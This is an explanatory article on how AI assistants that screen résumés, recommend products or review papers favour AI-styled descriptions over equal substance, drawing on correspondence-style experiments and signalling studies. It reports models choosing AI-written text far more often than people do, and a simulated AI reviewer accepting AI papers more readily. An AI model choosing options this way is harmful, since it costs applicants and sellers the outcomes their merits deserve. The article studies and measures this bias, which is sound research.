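# Training AI assistants to judge an option by its substance and not by who or what wrote it

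## What a delegated assistant judges, and the terms for it

Organisations and private people increasingly let AI systems choose for them. Employers use them to screen job applications, shoppers to decide which product to buy, and scientists to select papers for a review. The system almost always judges an option from a text about it, and increasingly another AI wrote or polished that text. In recent experiments, such systems have chosen options partly for the wording of their descriptions, especially wording that resembles an AI's, when the facts gave no reason to. Researchers are studying how to measure that influence and how to train it away without making the systems worse at telling a good option from a poor one.

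One job applicant's real résumé summary opens "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic", mentions over 20 years in customer service, stresses personnel and process management, and ends with a "solid team player" who gets on with clients. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to polish this summary without adding skills or dropping information. The result has the same three sentences in the same order. "Motivated" has become "highly motivated", and the applicant now wants to enhance customer satisfaction rather than maintain it. Otherwise, little but the phrasing has changed. An AI screener then receives two such summaries, labelled A and B, and is told to pick the stronger on relevance, skills and experience and to answer with a single letter.

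Both versions describe the same applicant, so the screener has almost nothing to compare except the prose. A single choice proves nothing, because the screener has to pick one. But if it picks the AI's version in pair after pair, as most of the models in that study did with their own rewrites, the applicant's qualifications cannot be the reason.

The screener is a *delegated assistant*, an AI system that chooses or ranks options on someone's behalf. The employer is its *principal*, the person or organisation it decides for. *Substance* means the facts about an option that bear on the principal's purpose, such as the 20 years of experience. *Presentation* is how the text expresses those facts, including wording, order, length, polish and layout. What counts as substance depends on the purpose. Graceful prose is presentation when the job is on a help desk, but substance when the job is writing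 advertisements.

Two texts that state the same relevant facts in different styles form an *equal-substance pair*. The customer-service summaries come close. Another pair from the same study differs in substance. The applicant mentioned a friendly attitude and a knack for network problems, while the AI, working from the rest of the résumé, listed a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and high customer satisfaction ratings. A screener that saw only those two summaries could have chosen the AI's because of the qualifications it listed.

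*Stylistic provenance* is what the style of a text suggests about its origin, such as a person, an AI, or perhaps one particular model. This may not match the actual origin, since people can write like machines, and a summary that a person drafted and an AI polished has no single author. An assistant has *provenance neutrality* if its choice stays the same when only the apparent origin of the text changes. A screener that always answered "A" would have this property and still be useless, so *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of AI résumé screening, pairs two requirements. Removing a relevant qualification from a résumé should never improve its evaluation, and changing the name or the order of presentation should not systematically alter that evaluation.

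It also matters whether the assistant is asked to judge a text or the thing it describes. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two product descriptions and asked which product a client should choose. They stress that the choice was between the products, "rather than between the promotional texts themselves". Someone can consistently think that one advertisement is better written and that the two products are equally good. It is a mistake to let approval of the text carry over to the product. Experiments do not always keep the two questions apart. Xu and colleagues told the AI screener to judge on skills and experience, but asked their human raters which summary better represented the original résumé, which is a question about the text.

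### How a language model makes a choice

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment (a word or part of one), picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Its developers set its internal numbers, often many billions of them, by training it to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of existing writing. They then train it further to follow instructions.

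A screener that answers "B" has read the instructions and both summaries and, in the simplest setting, computed a higher probability for "B" than for "A". Many current models write out some reasoning first, but they produce it in the same way and from the same input. No separate step extracts the facts and discards the phrasing unless someone builds one in. The facts and phrasing arrive in one string of text, and either can shift the probabilities. Saying that a model "prefers" a kind of text means only that it picks that kind more often.

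A principal can ask a model to score each option alone, choose between two, or rank a longer list. Roy and colleagues compared six variants on four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The form changed what the models detected. When three required qualifications were removed from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the same model shortlisted every version when it could answer only yes or no. Scores also mean different things from different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others.

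Asking for a direct comparison avoids the problem of scale, because nobody has to know what a score of 70 means. But the order of the options can then affect the judgment.

### Position bias and order swapping

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because it comes first or last. Its direction varies with the model and the task. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), the published version of their experiment, Laurito and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B chose the first of two products 73% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose the first of two paper abstracts 40% of the time. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested in 2026 picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first.

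The usual remedy is to show every pair twice, as (A, B) and then as (B, A). If the model picks the same slot both times, rather than the same text, its choice depended on position. *BayesJudge* (2026) contains such a test on summaries of news articles. Leaving ties aside, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a different result after the swap in 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and favored one position much less strongly. Some experimenters, including Xu and colleagues, show each pair once in random order. This spreads the effect of position evenly over the sample, but experimenters can't tell which individual decisions depended on it.

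Averaging over both orders removes a model's preference for a position, but it also pulls a real preference for one kind of text towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model takes the first option 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the other 20% of cases picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten. The AI text comes first in half the trials, so it wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 of them. The observed preference would be 58%, even though the model picks the AI text 90% of the time when position doesn't decide its choice.

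Position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). It is therefore a bigger concern than usual in tests of style, which compare options of equal substance.

Longer lists are harder to deal with because they have far more possible orders. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four résumés, but ten résumés have more than 3.6 million. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, point out that candidates for a recommendation form an unordered set, so the order in which they are listed should not affect the ranking. They found that evening out how often each position benefits does not necessarily make the rankings consistent. A model can favour every position equally on average and still reverse its ranking of two candidates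 when the rest of the list is reordered.

Scoring one option at a time removes the rival text, but some effects of order can remain. If the prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, a model may favour a score because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) addresses this by repeating the evaluation with the scores rearranged, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

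### Reward models and preference training

A *reward model* is a model that developers train to score answers, and then use to evaluate or train other models. The typical recipe, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, takes an existing language model, removes the part that predicts the next fragment, and puts in its place a layer that outputs a single number. What links these numbers to choices is a formula that goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model:

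P(A beats B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the AI's version of a summary a score of 2 and the applicant's own version a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the AI's version would win about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores would give 50%, which is the right prediction for two versions of equal substance if style carries no weight. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

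*Preference training* uses examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers can train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher, then train an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also skip the reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly. The pairs don't record why one answer was preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a person labelling the pairs may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident tone in an answer that is wrong. If the preferred answers tend to be long and polished, training can reward length and polish along with whatever else made those answers good. Developers can also use preference training to counter these biases, because they decide which pairs to include. For example, each answer in a pair can be a choice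 between the same two applicants, with the choice that follows the facts labelled as preferred.

### From swapped names to swapped styles

The basic experiment is older than language models. Economists wanted to know whether employers discriminate by race, but employers see far more about an applicant than a survey records, so a gap in hiring might reflect something the researcher can't see. A correspondence study avoids this problem by sending employers fictitious applications whose contents the researcher controls. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They assigned each résumé a name typical of either White Americans or African Americans at random, so differences between the résumés could not explain a gap in callbacks. Applicants with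 White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15.

They also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé brought White-sounding names nearly 30% more callbacks, but helped African-American-sounding names much less. So an irrelevant cue can change how much the relevant facts count, as well as adding or subtracting a fixed amount. An experiment that compares only equal candidates would not detect this.

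In *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data* (2007), Carlsson and Rooth ran a similar test with Swedish and Middle Eastern names on applications showing identical skills. Applications with Swedish names received 50% more callbacks. In a follow-up, *Is It Your Foreign Name or Foreign Qualifications?* (2008), they explained that reading such a gap as plain dislike assumes the application contains everything relevant about the applicant. Otherwise, an employer may use the name to guess at what is missing, which economists call statistical discrimination. They therefore made their applications very detailed. An assistant could similarly treat polished prose as a clue to facts that the text leaves out.

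Laurito and colleagues started from Carlsson and Rooth's design, and Xu and colleagues describe their work as a correspondence experiment after Bertrand and Mullainathan. Both studies keep the applicant or product the same and replace a person's wording with an AI's, much as the earlier experiments replaced one name with another. The text isn't labeled with its author, so the models have only the style to go by.

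Swapping a résumé's style is a less controlled test than swapping the name on it, because changing the style means rewriting the sentences, which can alter the facts. When the small model Llama 3.2-1B rewrote the customer-service summary, it added experience in "driving business growth", which the original never mentions. A rewrite can also be clearer than the original. Xu and colleagues try to separate the effect of authorship from that of content quality, meaning how effectively a résumé communicates the same information. Laurito and colleagues had people choose between the same texts without knowing who wrote them, reasoning that any real sign of quality in the prose should sway human readers too.

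## How much weight an option's presentation deserves

If prose can contain real signs of quality, an assistant that ignored it would sometimes choose worse. The argument for ignoring it anyway applies when two texts state the same relevant facts. The principal wants the better product, applicant or paper, not the better description of it. Once the assistant knows the facts, the style adds no information about the thing described, so it should not affect the choice.

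Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, state a version of this formally. For a given job, they sort everything that could be true of a candidate into relevant attributes, such as skills and years of experience, and irrelevant ones, such as a name or an unrelated hobby. Write R(a) for the relevant attributes of candidate a. A valid screener then meets two conditions:

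- If R(a) includes all of R(b) and something more, it prefers a.
- If R(a) = R(b), it treats a and b as equally qualified.

The conditions don't decide between most real pairs of applicants, because each applicant usually has something the other lacks. But if style is an irrelevant attribute, the condition on equal candidates directly implies neutrality. Most objections to neutrality are based on the claim that style is sometimes relevant.

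Each pair of texts has to be checked to see whether both state the same facts. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features and details, and a model then wrote a new description from that list. For the papers, a model wrote a new abstract from the full text. The new abstract could therefore include a result that the scientists had left out of their own, and an assistant that preferred it for that reason would be correctly judging its substance.

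The claim that style adds nothing once the facts are known is harder to check. In the language of probability, it says that

P(better | facts, style) = P(better | facts).

Laurito and colleagues argue that a model that prefers the AI-described product breaks this rule because it treats the marks of AI writing as evidence that the product is better. They call this an "epistemically irrational inference". They assume this without proving it, but their human judges did not share the models' preference, so the AI's prose probably contained no sign of quality that a person could detect. They allow that the models might be "superhuman" shoppers that detect something people miss, but they think a bias is more likely.

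In their experiment, authorship was uninformative because both texts described the same product. In a real market, sellers who use AI might differ from sellers who don't, and an assistant might notice the difference. So the inference is irrational only if no such correlation exists, or if the assistant has no good evidence of one. The experiment gave the models no such evidence, and its instructions even told them to choose if the products were "more or less functionally identical".

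Using style only to break ties can still do harm. If two applicants are equally good, the employer loses nothing when the assistant picks the one with smoother prose. But if many employers use the same assistant, the same people will lose every tie. The assistant also can't tell in advance which pairs are ties, so any weight on style that is large enough to settle them will also overturn some small but real differences.

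### When the prose is part of what the principal wants

When the job is writing, the quality of an applicant's prose is substance. But the assistant still has to consider what the prose is evidence of. A cover letter that an AI polished is weak evidence of how well the applicant writes alone. That may not matter if the job allows AI, because the employer may care only about the finished text, and then good sentences count no matter who or what wrote them. If the job doesn't allow AI, a supervised writing test would be far more informative than any guess from style. How good the writing needs to be also depends on the job. A help desk that answers customers by email needs clear writing, but not elegance.

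Laurito and colleagues similarly suggest that an abstract may be a sample of the paper's prose, so someone who writes a muddled abstract may well have written a muddled paper. They reach no firm verdict on their paper experiment, partly for this reason and partly because their human judges also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts.

An abstract is a sample of the paper's prose only if the same person wrote both. If a model wrote the abstract, its fluency shows how the model writes. Laurito and colleagues asked which paper to include in a literature review, where findings and methods usually matter much more than readability. Readability would count for more in a first-year reading list, but an assistant with access to the paper could judge that by reading a few pages of it.

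### Polish as evidence of care

A harder objection is that an application's style might be evidence of the applicant's carefulness, even for jobs in which nobody will read the employee's prose. An applicant who checks every comma may also check their code. Carefulness matters in almost any job, and applicants can't show it just by claiming it, because careless people call themselves careful too.

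Economists call this signalling, after a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. An action can reveal ability even if it is useless in itself, as long as it is easier for able people than for others. Writing a good job application takes effort. If people who would do the job well find this easier, they are more likely to do it, and employers can learn something about applicants from their applications.

Bayes' rule gives the weight that such a signal deserves:

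odds of strength after seeing polish = odds before × P(polish | strong) / P(polish | weak).

In this invented example, half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. Polished prose appears in 80% of strong applications and 40% of weak ones. It is twice as common in strong applications, so a polished applicant has a 67% chance of being strong. Then AI makes polish easy to produce, and it appears in 95% of strong applications and 90% of weak ones. It is now only about 1.06 times as common in strong applications, and the chance falls to 51%, so polish has gone from decent evidence of strength to almost none.

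| Invented market | Polish among strong | Polish among weak | Chance of strength if polished | Chance of strength if unpolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| AI makes polish cheap | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The last column shows that a lack of polish still counts against an applicant in the new market, although only 7.5% of applicants lack it. This is entirely because 10% of weak applicants lack polish, compared with 5% of strong ones. If the people who don't use AI are mostly those who can't pay for it or don't know about it, that gap could vanish, and the 33% would become 50%.

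An assistant that keeps using the old ratio in the new market misjudges an applicant's chance of being strong by about 15 percentage points on average. An assistant that ignores polish and always answers 50% is off by about 2.5 points on average. This second assistant is off by 17 points for the few unpolished applicants, but by only one point for everyone else.

The percentages also have to describe applicants whose applications list the same facts. Suppose careful people tend to earn better reviews from past clients, and the application includes those reviews. The reviews then already reflect some of the carefulness that polish would suggest, so an assistant that gives full weight to both counts the same evidence twice.

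### What cheap AI writing did to the signal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured such a change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short cover letter. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

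A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant appeared to have read the job post and understood the task. The other four covered more general qualities, such as clear English, a professional tone and a mention of the right skills. Galdin and Silbert gave the tailoring criteria double weight, but gave a proposal no credit for tailoring if it was a near copy of another by the same freelancer.

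Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as a $25.67 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. From late March 2024, it improved them as much as a $14.85 price cut.

Employers had good reason to value these proposals at first. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort by the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half. Proposals that took longer tended to score higher, and among hired freelancers, those who had spent more time were more likely to finish the job and get five stars. Each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of that outcome. In the later period, the link between score and outcome was indistinguishable from zero. Time spent still predicted a good outcome, but employers could no longer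 tell from the proposals who had spent it. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The tool's proposals averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

The comparison is imperfect because outcomes are known only for freelancers who got the job. Galdin and Silbert think this probably makes the earlier link look weaker than it was. The later figures suggest that human employers adjusted slowly, since they still gave some weight to a score that no longer predicted results.

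Employers' preferences before ChatGPT considerably narrow the objection from care. Employers valued the tailoring criteria, but the value they placed on the general criteria was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The signal that worked was evidence that the applicant had read the particular job post. Clean, professional prose alone seems to have earned little, even when it took effort.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT, but with written signals removed. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Losing a good signal can therefore lead to worse hiring. An assistant can't undo that loss by continuing to reward the prose, so it needs other evidence, such as work samples.

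Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same website reacted to the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs over eight months. They measured tailoring differently, by the keyword overlap between a cover letter and the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers couldn't see who had used it. The drop came within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work.

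Those employers changed how they read applications because the applicants had changed. An assistant whose weights stay fixed after training can't do the same without new instructions or new training. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or job completion after the launch, though they call this finding preliminary. The large losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation had not appeared, at least in those first months.

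### Unclear writing, low effort and invented claims

Good writing can also help by making the facts easier to find, even when it signals nothing. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view" and contrast it with the "signaling view", on which the quality of the writing is itself a clue to ability. If the signaling view is right, software that removes errors also removes a useful warning and should leave employers disappointed with the people they hire, whereas the clarity view predicts no such disappointment because the errors only obscured the facts.

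Van Inwegen and colleagues ran an experiment on a large online labour market in the summer of 2021. Of 480,948 new jobseekers, a random half got a grammar and style checker that underlined mistakes in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. The tool was not a generative AI that wrote the text for them. Jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to be hired, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Employers rated those they hired from this group 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for hires without the tool. The study could have missed a small decline in quality among the extra hires, but the researchers calculate that they would probably have detected one of 0.2 standard deviations.

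This supports the clarity view, and it fits what happened on Freelancer.com better than it seems to. A grammar checker leaves a résumé at least as informative as before, but when a tool writes a tailored letter in one click, the letter is no longer evidence that the applicant read the job post.

The objection from clarity applies to a delegated assistant only in limited cases. If a reader can't recover a fact from one of two texts, the texts don't give that reader the same facts, and the reader should prefer the clearer one on that point. But a language model can often extract the facts from clumsy prose. For example, the checker suggested changing "Rooms that are tiny" to "Tiny rooms", which adds no information about the rooms. If a sentence is ambiguous, the assistant can put less trust in only that claim, or ask the applicant what it means.

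Other objections would have the assistant mark AI prose *down* instead. One is that such prose suggests low effort. This has some merit, since Cui and colleagues found that freelancers sent most AI-generated letters with little or no editing. But when the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer revising a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. So both careless and careful applicants use AI, and an AI-sounding letter could come from either. Such a letter also isn't reliable evidence of AI use, since Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as error-prone. Marking down AI-sounding prose would therefore penalize people who revised their drafts carefully and some who never used AI.

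Invented claims are a more serious worry. When Laurito and colleagues prompted a model to make its product descriptions attractive to buyers, the results tended to be more exaggerated than the sellers' own, so the researchers added a second prompt without that instruction. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one of the rewritten résumé summaries included experience that the original didn't mention. A false claim is a defect of substance, so the assistant should check claims against the work history, the product specification or the full paper. It should do this for every option, because people exaggerate too. If a claim in an AI-written text can't be checked, and good data show that such texts contain more false claims in that market, the assistant may trust it somewhat less.

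The rule that meets these objections is to give presentation weight only when it is evidence of something the principal needs, and only in proportion to the strength of that evidence. For a copywriting job, the prose of a genuine sample can count heavily. For a coding job, a tailored letter was moderate evidence of attention to the task in 2021 and close to none by 2024. For a choice between two toasters with the same specifications, the wording of the listing should count for nothing. Principals who know their market can set the weight themselves. If nobody has evidence of what style predicts, a weight close to zero is the safer default, especially when most applicants can produce polished writing with little effort.

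### Fairness to the people behind the texts

Judging people by their writing style may be unfair even when style predicts quality on average. Style varies with a person's first language, dialect and access to writing tools, which are weak evidence of skill at most jobs. Someone who follows the grammar of a dialect perfectly can look careless to a reader who expects standard English.

This affects many people in international markets. Only about 18% of the approved jobseekers in the experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues came from English-speaking countries. Galdin and Silbert note that many of the freelancers they studied live where English is not the majority language, and may need more effort to write error-free text.

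Suppose, using the same invented numbers as before, that polish appears in 80% of strong and 40% of weak applications by native speakers, but in only 40% of strong and 20% of weak applications by people writing in a second language. A lack of polish then lowers the chance that an application is strong from 50% to 25% for a native speaker, but only to 43% for a second-language writer. An assistant that uses the native speakers' figures for everyone will badly underrate second-language writers. To use the right figures, it would have to guess each applicant's first language, which few employers would want. The assistant can avoid this problem by giving polish no weight.

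Laurito and colleagues raise a similar concern about access to AI. They warn that if assistants favour AI-written descriptions, the price of an AI model becomes a "tax" on taking part in the market. On Freelancer.com, the writing tool was available only on plans starting at $8.95 a month, and GPT-4 cost $20 a month at the time. These sums matter little to a software company but more to a newcomer bidding on $30 jobs.

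The same tools can also reduce inequality. Cui and colleagues found that the freelancers whose earlier letters had been least tailored gained the most from AI help. An assistant that penalised AI prose would take that gain away, so training has to remove the original bias without creating the opposite one.

But a decision that ignores style can still be unfair in other ways. As cover letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on the site's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but Cui and colleagues point out that it may favour established workers over newcomers. A principal who tells an assistant to disregard the prose should also consider what the assistant will rely on instead.

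### What developers' published rules imply

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the five is specifically about how to weigh an option's wording, so readers have to infer any guidance on that.

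Faithfulness to intent is the most relevant value. An employer who asks for the stronger applicant presumably means the one who would do the job better, so a model that picks the smoother summary has misread the request. Honesty, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. By that standard, a screener that finds two applicants equal should report a tie and not present an arbitrary choice as a judgement of merit. Castleman and colleagues' ideal screener also abstains on equal pairs, and if it has to choose, it picks each group of applicants about half the time. Care covers the norms of the relevant profession and the circumstances of the people affected, which would include an applicant who never talks to the model but loses an interview because of it.

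The Model Spec also limits how far a model may impose neutrality on a principal who wants something else. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people about a mistake and then let them make it. For example, if an employer insists on polished cover letters for a warehouse job, the model could explain that polish now reveals little, and then follow the instruction, as long as doing so breaks no law or firm boundary.

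Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* with the principles and rules of action in the Model Spec. The neutrality of a model trained on a document like the constitution would depend less on a specific rule than on the model's own judgement of how a fair and competent assessor behaves.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals in its constitution. A principal who wants an assistant to disregard style therefore has to test whether style affects its choices.

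## The preference for AI-written descriptions

Laurito and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether style sways an assistant's choices, and the final version of their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in July 2025. They paired human and AI descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models choose between them. The human texts were real product listings, the scientists' own abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia.

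Five models served as both writers and choosers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, and Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. Each judged texts written by all five, giving 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item. Every pair appeared in both orders.

The models that wrote the descriptions received different material for each kind of item. For products, they worked from GPT-4's feature lists. For papers, they worked from the full text and were given a target length, because their abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the scientists'. For films, they received only the title and year, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the film in training. The human and AI descriptions are therefore closest to equal in substance for products and furthest from it for films.

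The prompts imitated requests that people might make of an assistant. In the product prompt that Laurito and colleagues printed in their 2024 draft, a client wants a decision, and the model has to answer "what do you recommend choosing?" by naming exactly one option. For the other comparisons, the model had to say which one paper "would be more appropriate to include in a literature review" or recommend one film to buy. The models answered in free text, and a second query converted each answer into a choice. Laurito and colleagues excluded answers that made no clear choice. These were rare for most models, but GPT-3.5 gave 44 in its 220 comparisons involving GPT-4's product descriptions.

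Żatuchin shows in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) that the five models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 77% to 95%. People who saw such pairs of descriptions without knowing who wrote each one chose GPT-4's version only 36% of the time.

| Items | Writer of the AI text | Models chose the AI's version | People chose the AI's version | Gap in percentage points |
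|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

### Why the human judges matter

GPT-4 might write better listings than sellers do, so the 89% alone does not show a bias. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which people chose the AI's version as the most that quality could explain, and count only the excess as AI–AI bias. By this measure, the models, which chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, had a bias of 17 points toward them and no bias toward GPT-3.5's film summaries.

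The product result is the most convincing because models favoured AI-written descriptions that people tended to reject. For GPT-4's abstracts and film descriptions, people and models both preferred the AI version, and models chose it more often. That is weaker evidence, because models could differ from people in this way just by being more consistent. If GPT-4's abstracts really were slightly better, people with varied tastes might pick them 61% of the time and a more consistent judge 78%, without any special liking for AI prose. Greater consistency can't explain the opposite preferences for product descriptions.

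The gap is 36 points wider for GPT-4's product descriptions than for its abstracts. The models account for 11 of those points and the people for 25, so the gap is smaller for abstracts mainly because people liked the AI's abstracts more than its product descriptions. This preference fits *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), in which human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. Length may also contribute, since Laurito and colleagues mention a length limit only for the abstracts, and longer product descriptions might have attracted the models and put people off.

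The human figures come from 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item. Laurito and colleagues hired them through an online job board and call the test preliminary. With so few judges, one or two people's tastes can change the results a lot. Suppose that all six judged equally many pairs, and that two typical judges were replaced by two people who always chose the AI's version. The rate at which humans chose GPT-4's film descriptions would rise from 58% to 72%, above the models' 70%. For its product descriptions, the rate would rise from 36% to 57%, still 32 points below the models'. So the finding that models favor AI-written product descriptions more than humans do is fairly safe, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the gap for films could easily disappear.

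People could also answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. In the 2024 draft, such answers made up only 8% of the judgments on GPT-4's product descriptions, too few to explain a gap of 53 points. The human judges saw only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there is no human baseline for texts by the other three models.

Other groups of people have preferred AI text. Crowd workers in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones in language tasks. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred AI content until they knew its source. If bias means how much more often a model chooses AI text than people do, its measured size depends on which people are used for comparison. The operator of a shopping assistant would learn more from a few hundred of its own customers than from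 these six judges.

### Authorship, style or quality

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter published in PNAS that September, accepted the central finding but questioned how to interpret it. The experiment did not tell the models who had written each text, so Yu suggested that they might be responding to superficial regularities of style and not to AI authorship. Human texts, especially those by amateurs, might also seem less polished, in which case part of the preference would reflect quality. And if developers train models to imitate effective communication, the models' preferences could be a sign of efficiency. Yu was unsure whether the remedy should be to correct the bias or to give more people access to AI writing help.

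In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since sellers often hire professionals to write listings and scientists put a lot of effort into abstracts. This is reasonable in general but doesn't establish who wrote these 109 listings, so Yu's proposal to include texts by known experts would still be a useful test. On efficiency, they replied that "effective" has no clear meaning without a human standard. Saying that AI writers communicate more effectively with AI readers than people do would only restate the problem in more favorable terms.

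The researchers largely conceded that the models may be reacting to style rather than authorship, with a "halo effect" that makes a product seem better because its description sounds like an AI wrote it. They argued that this is still a mistake and does the same harm to people. A seller loses the sale in either case, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. If the cause is style, hiding the author's identity won't remove the bias, and people who happen to write like an AI will benefit from it too.

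Models of that period were poor at recognising AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly distinguished human from AI prose only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. An older model could therefore hardly have favoured AI authors by identifying them, though a current one could in principle.

The preference might also partly reflect an ordinary social bias. Human prose sometimes reveals a writer's class, nationality or first language, and AI prose mostly doesn't. If a model marks down texts that show such signs, it will favor AI texts because they lack them. Laurito and colleagues suspect that this contributes, along with a separate response to AI prose, but their data can't distinguish the two effects.

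### Simulated peer review

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar preference in a longer and more realistic task. They simulated scientific publishing with two AI systems, one that wrote and revised papers and another that reviewed them. They took 100 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the writing system produce rival papers from the submissions' keywords. The system searched the literature, picked an idea, planned experiments and drafted the paper. It reported predicted results because running the experiments would have taken too long.

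The reviewing system used the DeepSeek-R1 model. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read the simulated authors' response and updated their reviews, and a simulated chair added a rating. The system accepted papers that averaged 6 or more. Li and colleagues first tried it on 100 real submissions, half of which ICLR had accepted. Its decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human reviewers' scores.

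The AI papers then averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. The difference is small on a ten-point scale, but the two averages fall on either side of the threshold, so 78% of the AI papers passed and 49% of the human ones did. In direct comparisons on the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. The writing system also revised rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them. Every AI paper had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human papers still failed after five. Li and colleagues report the same patterns with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 as reviewers.

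Li and colleagues showed human annotators the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer's scores most favoured the AI paper. The annotators usually disagreed with the reviewer, judging the human paper superior in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. These were the pairs in which the reviewer was most likely to be wrong, so the results don't show how often it errs overall.

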